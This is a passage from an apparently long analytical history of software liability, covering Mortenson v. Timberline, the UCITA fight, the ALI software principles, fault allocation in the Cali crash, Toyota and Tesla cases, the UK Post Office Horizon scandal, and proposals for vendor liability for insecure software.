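The Supreme Court of Washington came close to that departure in *MA Mortenson Co. v. Timberline Software Corporation* (2000), in an opinion by Justice Johnson. Mortenson, a large construction contractor, prepared its bids with a Timberline program that compared subcontractors' prices and searched for the cheapest combination that covered all the work. In July 1993 Mortenson sent a purchase order for eight copies of a new version to a local dealer, who signed it. Timberline's licence was printed on the disk pouches and inside the manuals. Mortenson said its staff had never seen the licence because the dealer unpacked and installed the program himself. The dealer remembered finding the packages already open.

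That December, Mortenson used the program to bid for a hospital project in Seattle. On the day of the bid, the program displayed the message "Abort: Cannot find alternate" 19 times. Mortenson submitted the bid anyway, won the contract, and then learned that its bid was about $1.95 million too low.

After Mortenson sued for breach of warranty, a Timberline memo came to light. It was written nearly seven weeks before the purchase order and described a bug that caused trouble only when four conditions were met. Its author concluded that the bug "does not appear to be a major problem". Other customers had encountered the bug, and Timberline had sent some of them a newer version of the software.

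Timberline's licence excluded liability for lost profits and other knock-on losses, and it capped damages at the licence fee. The court enforced it by seven votes to two. Johnson followed *ProCD* and reasoned that a software contract can form in layers, so that the customer accepts the licence by using the program. It didn't matter whether anyone at Mortenson had read the terms. Mortenson had used Timberline's licensed programs for years, and undisputed evidence showed that such licences were standard in the industry. The trial judge had said that he might have ruled differently "if this case had arisen in 1985 rather than 1997". Developers had therefore strengthened the case for enforcing these licences by using them widely.

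Mortenson also argued that the clause was unconscionable. Johnson doubted that a clause excluding knock-on losses in a contract between businesses could ever be unconscionable in substance. He contrasted Timberline's clause with terms that a New York court had refused to enforce in 1998, which required buyers of Gateway computers to use a French arbitration company and pay a $4,000 fee in advance. He also relied on an earlier decision that treated exclusions like Timberline's as a way of allocating "unknown or undeterminable risks". That reasoning fits the facts badly, because Timberline already knew about the bug when Mortenson placed its order and Mortenson did not.

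Justice Sanders dissented because he thought Mortenson's purchase order was the offer and the dealer's signature had accepted it, which made the licence only a proposal to change an existing contract. He would have sent the case back for a decision on whether Mortenson had agreed to the change.

Because the clause ended the lawsuit, no court decided whether the bug had caused the error. Timberline's president, Curtis Peltz, blamed Mortenson's operating system and staff, telling ENR that the estimators had failed to press a key that would have recalculated the bid. A jury might well have found the contractor partly at fault for ignoring 19 error messages.

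Peltz also defended the cap on price, asking whether he should charge "$990 for the program or $30,000". If Mortenson paid $990 a copy, its eight copies cost $7,920, and the most it could recover was about 0.4% of its loss. But the comparison exaggerates what liability would cost. A vendor would need the extra $29,010 a copy only if losses of this size struck about one copy in 67, and Timberline's own memo called the problems "rather obscure".

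Mortenson tried to add tort claims while its appeal was pending, but the lower courts refused and the Supreme Court did not consider the point. The licence also excluded liability to Mortenson for negligence and strict liability, though it could not have bound third parties. Even without a licence, tort claims of this kind were weak. The New Republic's *We Need Strict Laws If We Want More Secure Software* describes a Texas case from the same year in which an oil and gas company, Hou-Tex, accused a developer of failing to tell it about a bug. The court held that the economic loss rule barred Hou-Tex's negligence claim. The article also quotes a commentator who predicted in 1985 that the UCC "will not serve as a vehicle for manufacturers to limit their liability".

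### Kaner's objection

Kaner accepted limitation clauses between companies with real bargaining power, which he thought should be free to trade reliability for a lower price or an earlier delivery. He also admitted that nobody knew how to write a program without defects, and that too much liability could bankrupt the industry. But he objected to these clauses when customers could not negotiate, and argued that the law should then put the loss on whoever could prevent it most cheaply, which was usually the developer.

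Suppose a bug costs 20,000 customers $50 each, or $1 million in total, and would cost $100,000 to fix. If the bug costs the developer only $30,000 in support calls and refunds, the developer saves money by shipping the program without the fix. Kaner said that developers routinely shipped products with defects they knew about, and that some licences excluded liability even for those defects.

Easterbrook's answer was competition, but that requires customers to compare products and terms before they buy, and they can't easily compare terms sealed inside a box. Some licences also restricted information about quality. The one that came with Kaner's copy of McAfee's Viruscan prohibited publishing a review without the company's consent. Kaner's *Closing Notes on UCITA* (1999) recounts that Oracle used a similar clause that year to stop *PC Magazine* from publishing a comparison of database speeds.

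### The fight over UCITA

Software companies also wanted a statute. The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws, which drafts model laws for the states, had been working with the American Law Institute on Article 2B, a new part of the UCC for software licences. According to Braucher, a law professor who followed the project from the start, members of the institute had strong reservations about the draft's substance and technical quality. The institute withdrew in 1999. The commissioners continued alone, renamed the draft the Uniform Computer Information Transactions Act (UCITA) and approved it that July.

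UCITA would have written the *ProCD* rule into state law, with a right to a refund for mass-market customers who rejected terms they first saw after the sale. Kaner expected it also to make bans on critical reviews and reverse engineering presumptively enforceable in mass-market contracts. He expected it to let developers forbid customers to resell a program or give it away, and shut a program down remotely after cancelling a licence, subject to notice and other conditions. Kaner worried that hackers could use the same remote access, and compared the arrangement to buying a refrigerator from a seller who insists that the kitchen door stay unlocked in case of repossession.

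Supporters said the act would give small businesses consumer-style protection for the first time. Kaner replied that the "mass market" category excluded many ordinary purchases, such as a program for running a dentist's office. The dentist would lose the existing right to reject a product that did not match the contract, and might have no right to a refund if they first saw the licence after paying.

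Computer companies supported UCITA, along with some lenders and at least one car manufacturer. Opponents included librarians, newspaper publishers, insurance companies and the attorneys general of 25 states. The Federal Trade Commission sent a highly critical analysis. eWeek's *Knock UCITA Out* also lists the construction machinery maker Caterpillar among the opponents. Large companies buy software too, and UCITA would have weakened their starting position in negotiations.

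Only Virginia and Maryland enacted UCITA, both in 2000. It could still have applied to users in other states, because a licence can specify which state's law governs it, and a developer anywhere might have chosen Virginia's. Four states responded with "bomb shelter" laws. Vermont's law cancels a licence's choice of another state's law if that choice would bring in UCITA, according to Insurance Journal's *Alliance Hails Enactment of VT Electronic Commerce Bill* (2003). Iowa, North Carolina and West Virginia had similar laws.

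The commissioners could not win the American Bar Association's approval for the act. Bills in Nevada and Oklahoma then failed in 2003, and that August the commissioners stopped promoting it. The American Library Association's *NCCUSL Announces Decision on UCITA and Press Release* (2003) quotes both sides. The commissioners' president blamed "incessant politics" and said the critics had offered no concrete alternatives. Miriam Nisbet, who led the opposing coalition, called UCITA "the wrong act as well as the wrong time".

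UCITA's defeat kept its more aggressive provisions out of almost every state, but it did not help customers like Mortenson, because courts had already adopted the rule about late-arriving terms without a statute. The Washington court cited UCITA as evidence that *ProCD* represented the majority view, when only two states had enacted it.

### Congress and the millennium bug

Many older programs stored a year as two digits, so on 1 January 2000 they would read the year as 1900. A program working out the age of a loan made in 1995 would subtract 95 from 00 and get minus 95 years instead of five. Engineers warned that important systems could fail, and law firms set up special departments for the lawsuits they expected.

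Congress responded with the Y2K Act of 1999, which limited lawsuits before most of the feared harm could occur. According to Neuburger and Garde, the Act required victims to give notice before suing, which gave the other side a chance to repair the fault, and required the parties to keep their losses down. It also encouraged them to settle disputes out of court and gave companies incentives to prevent failures.

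The date passed without serious trouble, and few lawsuits followed. Neuburger and Garde suggest that limiting liability may have helped, because money may have gone to repairs instead of lawyers.

This is weak evidence for limiting liability in general. If few programs failed, there would have been few lawsuits with or without the act. Companies also started repairs well before 1999, when they still had good reason to fear being sued. And the bug was unusual because everyone knew what the fault was and when it would occur, and a business that ignored it would have been the first to suffer. A developer has much weaker reasons to repair an obscure fault in somebody else's bidding program.

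### A warranty against known defects

After UCITA failed, the American Law Institute returned to software contracts with principles that, like its Restatements, could guide judges but not bind them. *ALI Principles of the Law of Software Contracts* (2009), by Hillman and O'Rourke, the law professors who led the project, reports that the institute's members approved the principles unanimously on 19 May 2009.

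The most disputed provision was an implied warranty that the software has no material hidden defects the seller knows about. A licence could not disclaim this warranty. Kaner's *A first look at the proposed Principles of the Law of Software Contracts* presented it as a traditional commercial rule that a seller who knows of such a defect and doesn't disclose it must pay for the damage it causes.

Mortenson would have had a much better case under this rule. The memo showed that Timberline knew about the bug before the sale, and a customer was unlikely to discover a fault that appeared only under four conditions. The parties could still have disputed whether the bug was material and whether it caused the low bid. But Timberline could have avoided the claim by including a list of the four conditions in the box.

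Five days before the vote, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, which usually disagreed about software, sent the institute a joint letter asking for a delay. The Register's *Linux group, Microsoft form unholy alliance against US lawyers* (2009) described the proposal as a warranty of "no material defects", leaving out the words "known" and "hidden", which make the warranty narrow. The Linux Foundation (2009) argued that the principles would interfere with both open-source and commercial licences, and complained that outsiders had to pay to read the drafts. Mark Radcliffe, a licensing lawyer, told CBS News that judges might mistake practices almost unheard of in the industry for settled law.

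Radcliffe also complained that hardly any software lawyers had heard of the project. Kaner, who had worked on it, replied in CIO's *new software contract principles prompt worries* that developers' lawyers had taken part from the start and that the warranty had appeared in every draft he read. He also argued in *Principles of the Law of Software Contracts approved* that the rule would make "honest practice cheaper and safer than trying to beat the system".

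That is persuasive for a bug like Timberline's, but less so for a large program with thousands of known bugs, where a complete list would make the few that matter hard to find. A rule that depends on knowledge may also discourage testing, since a developer that never looks for a defect can't be liable for knowing about it.

The warranty seems to have had little influence on courts. The New Republic's account of software liability, which covers rulings after 2009, reports that judges still generally enforced the standard disclaimers. It concludes that users will have little success in court until legislation restricts the disclaimers.

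## Software in aircraft, cars and accounts: how fault was divided, 1995 to 2026

Passengers and pedestrians injured by faulty software were not barred from claiming by the economic loss rule or by a licence like the one that defeated Mortenson's claim. Developers paid for some of the deaths and injuries caused by software in aircraft and cars. The disputes were mostly about proof and how much of the blame belonged to the person at the controls.

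### One letter at Cali

On the evening of 20 December 1995, American Airlines Flight 965 flew into a mountain under a fairly clear sky while approaching Cali, Colombia. Four of the 163 people on board survived, according to *Boeing 757-223*, a summary by the US aviation regulator, the FAA.

The Boeing 757 had a flight management system, a computer that steers towards points the pilots choose from a database. The crew had accepted a more direct approach at short notice and wanted to head for Rozo, a radio beacon near Cali that their chart marked with the letter R. In the database, R brought up a beacon near Bogotá, and selecting Rozo required typing its full name. Los Angeles Times' *American Airlines Blames Code in Computer for Colombia Crash* puts Bogotá 132 miles away in the opposite direction. The crew selected R without checking its position, and the aircraft began to turn away from Cali.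 They noticed and turned back, but they had kept descending, and there was now a mountain in their path.

Colombia's official *Cali Accident Report* blamed the crew first, for planning the approach badly and continuing it after they lost track of where they were. It listed the mismatch between the chart and the database as a contributing factor.

American Airlines paid about $300 million to the victims of the Cali crash and their families, then sued two suppliers for a share of it. Honeywell had made the flight computer. Jeppesen, whose faulty charts had led to the *Saloomey* and *Brocklesby* rulings, had supplied the navigation data. American admitted that its crew were mainly to blame but also blamed "a defective database", FlightGlobal reported. After a nine-week trial, which CBS News covered, a federal jury in Miami found that the two suppliers had produced a defective product. It put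 75% of the fault on American, 17% on Jeppesen and 8% on Honeywell. If the full $300 million were divided that way, American would bear $225 million, Jeppesen $51 million and Honeywell $24 million. Aviation Week's *Jury Finds Jeppesen, Honeywell Partially At Fault In Cali Crash* reported that American said it agreed with the verdict.

Jurors don't explain how they reach such numbers. In an earlier case, a judge had to divide the blame between Jeppesen and Bonanza Air Lines for another crash. He wrote in an opinion reproduced by Casemine that he knew of no formula, mathematical or otherwise, for doing so.

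The Cali verdict went a little further than the chart cases. The chart in *Saloomey* stated something false about an airport, whereas at Cali two accurate sources used the same letter for different places. The verdict is a weak precedent, though, because a jury's finding doesn't bind later courts. It also mattered little to the bereaved, because the airline had already paid them. The dispute over software was between three companies that could all afford a nine-week trial.

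### A throttle fault nobody could reproduce

Investigators at Cali recovered the fatal entry from the flight computer's memory, but the lawyers in *Bookout v. Toyota* had no comparable evidence. In September 2007, Jean Bookout, 76, was leaving an Oklahoma freeway in a 2005 Toyota Camry when the car sped down the off-ramp and crashed. She was badly hurt, and her passenger, Barbara Schwarz, died. Toyota said Bookout had pressed the accelerator instead of the brake.

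In the Toyota Camry, a sensor measured the pedal's position and a computer controlled the throttle, with no cable between the pedal and the engine. By 2011 hundreds of owners were suing Toyota over cars that they said had accelerated by themselves, but a federal investigation had found no flaw in the electronics. That spring Toyota agreed to let the plaintiffs' experts read its source code. The Los Angeles Times' *Toyota agrees to reveal computer code in sudden-acceleration cases* (2011) notes that the company had called the code its "crown jewels".

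The plaintiffs' lawyers hired Michael Barr, an engineer who specialises in embedded software (programs built into machines). Barr (2013) says in *An Update on Toyota and Unintended Acceleration* that he led a team of seven engineers in the review from January 2012.

Barr's theory was based on how the throttle computer divided its work among small programs, called tasks. One task calculated the throttle opening and ran several of the checks meant to catch a runaway engine. The computer recorded in memory which tasks were running. If an electrical disturbance or another part of the program changed a single bit of that record from 1 to 0, the task could stop. The throttle would then stay where it was, and those checks would stop too. A separate monitor, called the watchdog, was supposed to detect this, but Barr concluded that it did not do so reliably. AECL had made a similar mistake with the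 Therac-25 by relying on software to guard against its own errors.

Barr told the trade journalist Junko Yoshida that his team had flipped one bit in real cars and made the drivers lose control of engine speed. *Toyota Case* (Yoshida, 2013) reports that *Bookout* was the first sudden-acceleration case in which a jury heard extensive evidence from embedded-software experts. In slides published by the Center for Auto Safety (2013), Barr calls the code's quality unreasonable and its safety design a "house of cards".

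Flipping a bit on purpose shows what would happen after such a fault, but not how often the fault occurs by itself or whether it occurred in Bookout's car. This kind of memory loses its contents when the power goes off, so the car held no trace of what had gone wrong. The lawyers had to argue by elimination. They said the software could fail in this way and the safeguards would not have stopped it, and they used evidence from the road to rule out driver error. Long skid marks suggested that Bookout had pulled the parking brake, which a driver would be unlikely to do if she believed the car was responding normally. Barr went further and told the court that she had not pressed the wrong pedal, according to Middleboro Review's *Embedded Expert* (2013).

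American product law has long allowed this kind of argument. Under the Third Restatement, a jury may infer a defect when an accident is of a kind that defects ordinarily cause and the evidence rules out other causes as the sole explanation. Bookout's lawyers therefore had to persuade jurors only that a software fault was more likely than not, without identifying the bit.

On 24 October 2013 the jury awarded $3 million in compensation. It also found that Toyota had shown "reckless disregard", which allowed the jury to add punitive damages, a further sum meant to punish. According to Safety Research & Strategies (2013), a consultancy that investigates product hazards, Toyota settled within hours, before the jury could set that sum.

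There was strong evidence that the code was badly designed, but much weaker evidence of what happened on the day of the crash. Drivers do press the wrong pedal, and a driver who has done so may pull the parking brake in a panic. NASA engineers had examined the electronics for the federal investigation and found nothing. Beasley Allen, the law firm that represented Bookout, says Toyota withheld some of the code from NASA and misdescribed the memory protection. If so, the official finding is weaker evidence, but the firm has an obvious interest in saying this. *Jury Finds 'Reckless Disregard' in Toyota Unintended-Acceleration Death* notes that Toyota had won a California case earlier the same month. Bookout's case settled, so no appeal court reviewed Barr's theory.

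Toyota then settled most of the remaining cases, according to a plaintiffs' lawyer quoted in Safety Research & Strategies' *Unfortunate Chapter Continues*. Accounts of the software dispute sometimes include two later events that add little to it. In March 2014, Toyota agreed to pay $1.2 billion to end a federal fraud case over its public statements about floor mats and sticking pedals. A jury later awarded $11 million over another runaway Toyota, but the same lawyer thought that verdict was irrelevant to electronic throttles.

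### Autopilot and the dropped phone

Toyota and Bookout disagreed about what the driver had done, but in *Benavides v. Tesla* nobody disputed that the driver had behaved badly. On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot switched on. Autopilot steers the car and controls its speed but needs an attentive driver. McGee dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit an SUV parked on the shoulder, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside it.

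Tesla blamed McGee alone, because he was speeding and had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the automatic speed control. The plaintiffs relied on strict liability for a design defect and for failure to warn. They argued that Tesla should have prevented drivers from using Autopilot on roads it was not designed for, and should have monitored drivers' attention more closely.

The plaintiffs also emphasized Tesla's marketing. Their lead lawyer told the jury that the name "Autopilot" itself showed a willingness to mislead people, according to Value the Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million in Autopilot crash*. Jurors heard Elon Musk's public claims about the system as well. If Tesla had encouraged drivers to trust the car too much, McGee's inattention was foreseeable and the design should have allowed for it. The marketing evidence could also persuade a jury that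 the company deserved punishment.

The plaintiffs relied on crash data, as those in *Bookout* had relied on source code. Tesla had said it did not have certain data from the seconds before the collision, but a forensic expert hired by the plaintiffs found it. Tesla said it had made an honest mistake.

In August 2025 the jury put 33% of the fault on Tesla and the rest on McGee. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) gives the compensatory damages as $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. Those sums are Tesla's 33% share of the full losses.

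| | Full loss | Tesla's 33% |
|---|---|---|
| Benavides's estate | $59.0 million | $19.5 million |
| Angulo | $70.0 million | $23.1 million |
| All compensatory damages | $129.0 million | $42.6 million |
| Punitive damages | | $200.0 million |
| Tesla's total bill | | $242.6 million |

The other $86.4 million was McGee's share, and he had already settled with the plaintiffs. Because Florida has largely abolished joint and several liability, the plaintiffs could not collect his share from Tesla. Under the older rule, Tesla might have owed the whole $129 million, and its total bill could have reached $329 million.

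Because fault was divided, Tesla did not have to pay two thirds of the compensation, but it still owed all of the punitive damages, which made up 82% of its total bill. Tesla had turned down a $60 million settlement, according to Electrek (2026). That would have been a sensible decision if Tesla had owed only compensation, since its share was $17 million less than the settlement.

Fortune's *Tesla lawyers ask judge to throw out $243 million verdict* (2025) reported the company's first challenge, filed later that August. Judge Beth Bloom rejected it in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supported" the verdict. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, and on 9 July several groups filed briefs supporting it. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) objected to a legal duty to install features that are not standard in the industry. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) argued that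 Tesla had done nothing reprehensible enough to justify punishment. The Eleventh Circuit had not ruled by August 2026.

Florida's attorney general, with those of Alabama and Georgia, asked the court to overturn the judgment against Tesla or order a new trial. Failing that, they asked it to cut the punitive award to three times the compensatory damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. That limit would lower the award only if it applied to Tesla's share of those damages. Three times Tesla's $42.6 million share is about $128 million, which would reduce its total to about $170 million. Three times the full $129 million would be $387 million, far more than the jury awarded.

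### Why the shares differed

The operator bore most of the fault in both divided verdicts, but for different reasons. American's pilots were professionals whose job included checking the computer, although their equipment had misled them as they tried to land. McGee was an ordinary customer, and the jury could believe that Tesla's own publicity had made him less careful. It still put only 33% of the fault on Tesla, perhaps because he had taken his eyes off the road at 62 mph. Two verdicts are too few to show how juries generally weigh a person's mistake against a machine's. Researchers have also put this question to mock jurors in experiments on AI.

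The operator's share of fault can fall to nothing when software overrides the operator's control. In the Boeing 737 Max, a program that relied on a single sensor repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it. One aircraft crashed in 2018 and another in 2019. Boeing accepted liability for compensating the families of passengers on the second, an Ethiopian Airlines flight, so juries in those cases decided only how much it owed. In May 2026, one jury awarded $49.5 million to the family of Samya Stumo, a 24-year-old passenger (Yamat, 2026).

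Fault in *Bookout* was closer to all or nothing. Either the driver had pressed the wrong pedal or the throttle had stuck open by itself, and the first would clear the software while the second would clear the driver. A developer in that position has a strong reason to blame the operator, who then needs technical evidence to respond.

Such evidence is expensive. Barr's team began work 21 months before a verdict that awarded $3 million to two families, and few lawyers would pay seven engineers to read a car's code for one case of that size. The work was affordable because hundreds of plaintiffs were suing over similar cars and could use the same findings. Serious injuries also made each case worth more and kept Toyota from relying on a contract to limit what it owed. A business that lost $50,000 because of a bug would have neither advantage. Even if a court ordered the developer to hand over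 its code, hiring an expert to read it could cost more than the claim was worth.

### Horizon and the presumption that computers work

In Britain, the self-employed subpostmasters who run most Post Office branches had to answer for mistakes made by Horizon, an accounting system they could not see inside. Fujitsu developed Horizon, and the Post Office, the deployer, required its branches to use it from 1999. When Horizon showed a shortfall at a branch, the Post Office demanded the money from the subpostmaster and often prosecuted. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 subpostmasters of theft, fraud and false accounting based on Horizon's figures, according to the Law Gazette.

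Some of the missing money had never existed. In 2015 a subpostmaster in Dalmellington, Scotland, recorded a transfer of £8,000 in cash to another branch. The screen froze, so she pressed Enter several more times. Horizon recorded a new transfer each time, four in all, so the accounts showed a shortfall of £24,000.

Such errors were very hard to expose in court because English courts have presumed since 2000 that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence that it was not. Before then, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone relying on a computer's output to show that the machine was working properly, or that any fault had not affected the result. The Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, recommended repealing section 69 in 1997, partly because prosecutions might fail on a technicality. Mason (2025), in *The use of evidence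 generated by software in criminal proceedings*, objects that the presumption comes from cases about mechanical instruments. Software faults can be harder to recognise than a stopped clock, because a program can work correctly thousands of times and then go wrong in circumstances that nobody has tested.

A defendant could in theory rebut the presumption, but Fujitsu and the Post Office held the records of Horizon's faults, and a subpostmaster usually saw only an unexplained shortfall on a screen. Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer and former director of the civil liberties group Liberty, argued in a February 2026 debate that repealing section 69 had in effect reversed the burden of proof in some cases. Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) reproduces her speech.

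About 550 subpostmasters sued as a group in *Bates v Post Office*, with money from a litigation funder, and won. They had their own computer expert and obtained Fujitsu's internal records of errors, which the Post Office had at first resisted disclosing. In December 2019 Mr Justice Fraser found that bugs in Horizon had caused shortfalls in branch accounts, that the original version had not been robust, and that Fujitsu's staff could alter branch accounts remotely. He compared the Post Office's insistence that Horizon was reliable to maintaining that the earth is flat. The Post Office had tried to have him removed halfway through the case, but he refused to step down and the Court of Appeal would not hear an appeal. That court's decision was still drawing comment when Rose (2026) reported on it in *Coulson persuaded not to speak out over Post Office slur*.

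The claimants won but were not fully compensated. The Post Office had settled for £57.75 million a few days before the judgment, and legal and funding costs took most of it, leaving each claimant roughly £20,000. According to Parallel Parliament, Lord Beamish, who had campaigned for the subpostmasters as an MP, told the House of Lords in March 2026 that the Post Office had spent more than £100 million of public money defending its position.

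The judgment helped to overturn the convictions. The Court of Appeal began quashing them in groups in 2021, and Parliament quashed most of the rest by statute in 2024. According to a summary of *Letter from the Minister for Victims* (Davies-Jones, 2026), the Ministry of Justice had assessed 1,002 cases under that Act by 23 October 2025 and identified 611 people whose convictions the Act had quashed. Taxpayers have funded the later compensation schemes, and in the February debate Chakrabarti was still asking what Fujitsu had done to repay them.

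Unlike the American cases, Horizon involved criminal trials, and the Post Office chose to prosecute even though it knew about some of the faults. In comments reported by BCS, the professional body for computing, the Ministry of Justice attributes the convictions to deliberate failures to investigate and disclose evidence, and says that changing the presumption would not have prevented them. The ministry is probably right that section 69 would not have been enough by itself. Courts had come to accept quite thin evidence under it, and in 1993 the House of Lords let a store detective vouch for a shop's computerised tills. But the ministry leaves out how the presumption made those failures easier to hide. Because the Post Office did not have to prove that Horizon worked, it could wait for defendants to find faults instead of looking for them itself.

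Reform has been slow. The ministry asked for views in January 2025, in *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025). In February 2026 Chakrabarti proposed restoring section 69. In March she proposed a narrower amendment that would have abolished the presumption and required proof of reliability only where a party could reasonably challenge the evidence. She withdrew both. Lord Arbuthnot, another long-standing campaigner, said that the minister preferred to change the rules of criminal procedure. He added that French, German and Indian law all require more proof of computer evidence without bringing their criminal courts to a halt, as Parallel Parliament records.

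The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, which writes those rules, approved a draft on 1 May for ministers to discuss with the peers. Its *1 May 2026 minutes* (2026) show that members worried about the "potentially severe consequences" of having to prove in every case that a computer was working. The concern is reasonable because almost every prosecution now includes phone records or similar evidence. The committee made its next set of rules on 29 June without the change. Arbuthnot had pointed out in March that new rules would leave the presumption itself in place.

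## Insecure software and the campaigns for vendor liability, 2000 to 2026

Unlike the faults in Horizon and the Therac-25, which did harm by themselves, a vulnerability is a flaw that does harm only when an attacker exploits it, for example to steal customer records or to lock a company's files and demand a ransom. Since about 2000, security experts, law professors and eventually the White House have argued that the vendor (the developer that sells the software) should pay for some of this damage. This is the longest campaign for software liability, and it has not produced a statute in the United States.

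### What stops a hacking victim from suing the developer

The attacker is the obvious person to sue, but is usually unknown, abroad or unable to pay. A victim who sues the developer instead has to explain why the developer should be liable for someone else's crime. Courts may treat the attack as an intervening cause, a later act that breaks the causal link between the developer's carelessness and the harm.

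Courts do make some people guard against crime. In *Kline v. 1500 Massachusetts Avenue* (1970), a landlord in Washington had stopped employing a doorman despite knowing about a series of assaults in the building's common areas. The court held the landlord liable to a tenant who was then attacked, partly because only the landlord could make those areas safer. *Software Torts and Software Contracts* (Musser, 2025) notes that a developer is in a similar position, since customers trust it with valuable data and often cannot protect the program themselves. But *Kline* depended on what the landlord knew about crimes already happening in the building. Courts have been less willing to make manufacturers anticipate crime, and have rejected claims against the makers of bullets used in a mass shooting, fertiliser used in a bomb and Tylenol capsules that a criminal had poisoned.

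Most losses from hacking are also purely financial, so the economic loss rule often bars a negligence claim, though the rule varies by state. In 2014, after hackers stole customers' card details from the retailer Target, a federal judge examined the law of eleven states and found that six of them did not bar the claims at that early stage of the case. But Target was a deployer, and customers generally sue the business that lost their data, rarely the developer of the software the hackers broke into.

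The business itself could sue the developer, but the developer's licence usually excludes or caps the claim. Judge Easterbrook had defended such terms, arguing that dissatisfied customers could buy from a rival. That option was limited for operating systems. Windows had 95% of the market in February 2006, according to figures cited in *Tort Liability for Vendors of Insecure Software* (Scott, 2008).

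### Proposals from 2002 to 2008

In *Cybersecurity Today and Tomorrow* (2002), a panel of the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, said the market gave companies too little reason to invest in security. The panel suggested that lawmakers consider making software vendors and system operators more liable for breaches and requiring companies to report serious ones. Congress passed a reporting law for operators of critical infrastructure in 2022 but did not act on liability.

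Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, made an economic case much like Kaner's in essays and talks during the same years. He argued that developers spend too little on security because most of the benefit goes to other people. He thought a court should divide the loss among the attacker, the developer and the owner of the network, instead of leaving it all with the owner. He also expected insurers to charge careless developers more, so bad security would cost them money before anyone was hacked.

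Michael Rustad and Thomas Koenig tried to turn this reasoning into a legal claim. In *The Tort of Negligent Enablement of Cybercrime* (2005), they proposed that a developer should be liable if its carelessness let criminals exploit a known vulnerability. They drew on product liability, malpractice, and the law on landlords and shops that fail to protect people from foreseeable crime. Limiting the tort to known vulnerabilities made it harder for a developer to argue that the criminal's intervening act was unforeseeable. Courts did not adopt the proposal, and Musser describes torts that hold a defendant liable for enabling another person's wrong as still deeply controversial.

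In Britain, the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee reached a similar conclusion in *Personal Internet Security* (2007), after an inquiry in which Schneier gave evidence. The committee recommended that the government work with other European countries on vendor liability, beginning with cases where a victim could prove negligence. It saw this as a step towards a broader system of liability and consumer protection. The government did not adopt the recommendation, but the EU later legislated on product security in its Cyber Resilience Act.

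In a 2008 article, Scott considered negligence, product liability and malpractice as possible claims against developers. He also saw a contradiction in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after the accounting frauds at Enron and other companies. In his reading, the Act made executives certify that their computer systems were secure and threatened them with prison if they were wrong, but required no certification from the companies that wrote the software. This overstates the executives' burden, because the Act covers financial reports and the controls behind them, and its criminal penalties apply to people who knowingly certify a false report. But Scott was right that Congress had put a new duty on software customers and none on developers.

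### How much care should the customer take?

Scott and his predecessors mostly asked how to make developers more careful. In *Tort Liability for Software Developers* (2009), the economists and lawyers Beard, Ford and colleagues pointed out that customers can also prevent some attacks, and that a badly chosen rule might make customers careless.

They divide software into two kinds. "Intrinsic" software is part of a larger product, such as the code in a car's anti-lock brakes. The driver may not know the code exists and can't make it safer. "Extrinsic" software is a program that customers choose, install and use directly, such as a web browser. Its safety depends partly on whether they install repairs (called patches), keep their antivirus software up to date and avoid opening suspicious attachments.

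Let c be what the developer spends on care and v what the customer spends. The probability of an accident, p, depends on both, and h is the harm if one happens. The best outcome is the one that minimises the total cost:

c + v + p(c, v) × h

For intrinsic software, the customer's care makes no difference. Strict liability works well here because the developer pays for both its precautions and any harm, so it has a reason to minimize the total. A negligence rule can produce the same result, but only if the court correctly works out how much care was worth taking.

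For cases where both sides can help, Beard and colleagues use an example with a possible loss of $100:

| Developer spends | Customer spends | Chance of accident | Expected loss | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $0 | 15% | $15 | $15 |
| $0 | $2 | 12% | $12 | $14 |
| $3 | $0 | 10% | $10 | $13 |
| $3 | $2 | 6% | $6 | $11 |

The total cost is lowest when both the developer and the customer take care. If the developer is never liable, it spends nothing on care. The customer, who bears every loss, spends $2 to save $3, and the total is $14. Under strict liability, the developer spends $3 to save $5. The customer spends nothing, knowing the developer will pay for any loss, and the total is $13.

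A negligence rule brings the total down to $11. The developer spends $3 because a careful developer owes nothing. The customer bears any remaining loss, so they spend $2 to reduce it by $4. Strict liability can also reach $11 if careless customers lose their right to compensation, a defence known as contributory negligence. The remaining $6 of expected loss falls on the customer under negligence and on the developer under strict liability with this defence.

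How often people use a product also matters. In another of the article's examples, each use requires $3 of precautions and still causes an expected $10 of harm to others. A third use is worth only $9 to the user, less than its total cost of $13, so two uses would be best. Under a negligence rule, a careful user pays only the $3 and goes ahead with the third. Strict liability prevents this when the user causes the harm, but it removes the victim's reason to cut back on their own activity. When both sides' activity matters, none of the usual rules corrects both. Beard and colleagues suspect that security depends more on how customers use software than on how many copies a developer sells, which would favour negligence for extrinsic programs.

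The model is a good argument against ignoring the customer's behaviour, but most states already consider that behaviour through comparative fault, often in product liability cases too. The example is therefore weaker evidence against strict liability than it first appears.

Beard and colleagues also doubt that extrinsic software needs much liability. They argue that informed customers will compare the "full price" of rival programs, meaning the purchase price plus the losses they expect, and that online reviews provide the information. Reviews can show that a program is slow or crashes often, but they can't list vulnerabilities that nobody has found yet, and customers rarely see the source code.

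The division between the two kinds of software has also become less clear since 2009. The article assumed that customers decided when to install patches. Many developers now install updates automatically over the internet, so a customer may have no more control over a program on an office computer than a driver has over the software in a car's brakes.

### From the Solarium Commission to the White House

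In 2019 Congress created the Cyberspace Solarium Commission to plan the country's defence against cyberattacks. Its March 2020 report recommended making the company that assembles a finished product liable for attacks on "known and unpatched vulnerabilities". The commission later published a draft statute.

Under the draft, as Musser describes it, a developer would have met its duty by releasing a patch within 90 days of learning about a vulnerability. Otherwise, victims could have recovered for injuries, property damage and financial losses above $75,000. This would have overridden the economic loss rule for larger losses, and the fixed deadline would have saved courts from deciding what reasonable care required. To keep developers solvent, the draft capped damages at 15% of annual revenue.

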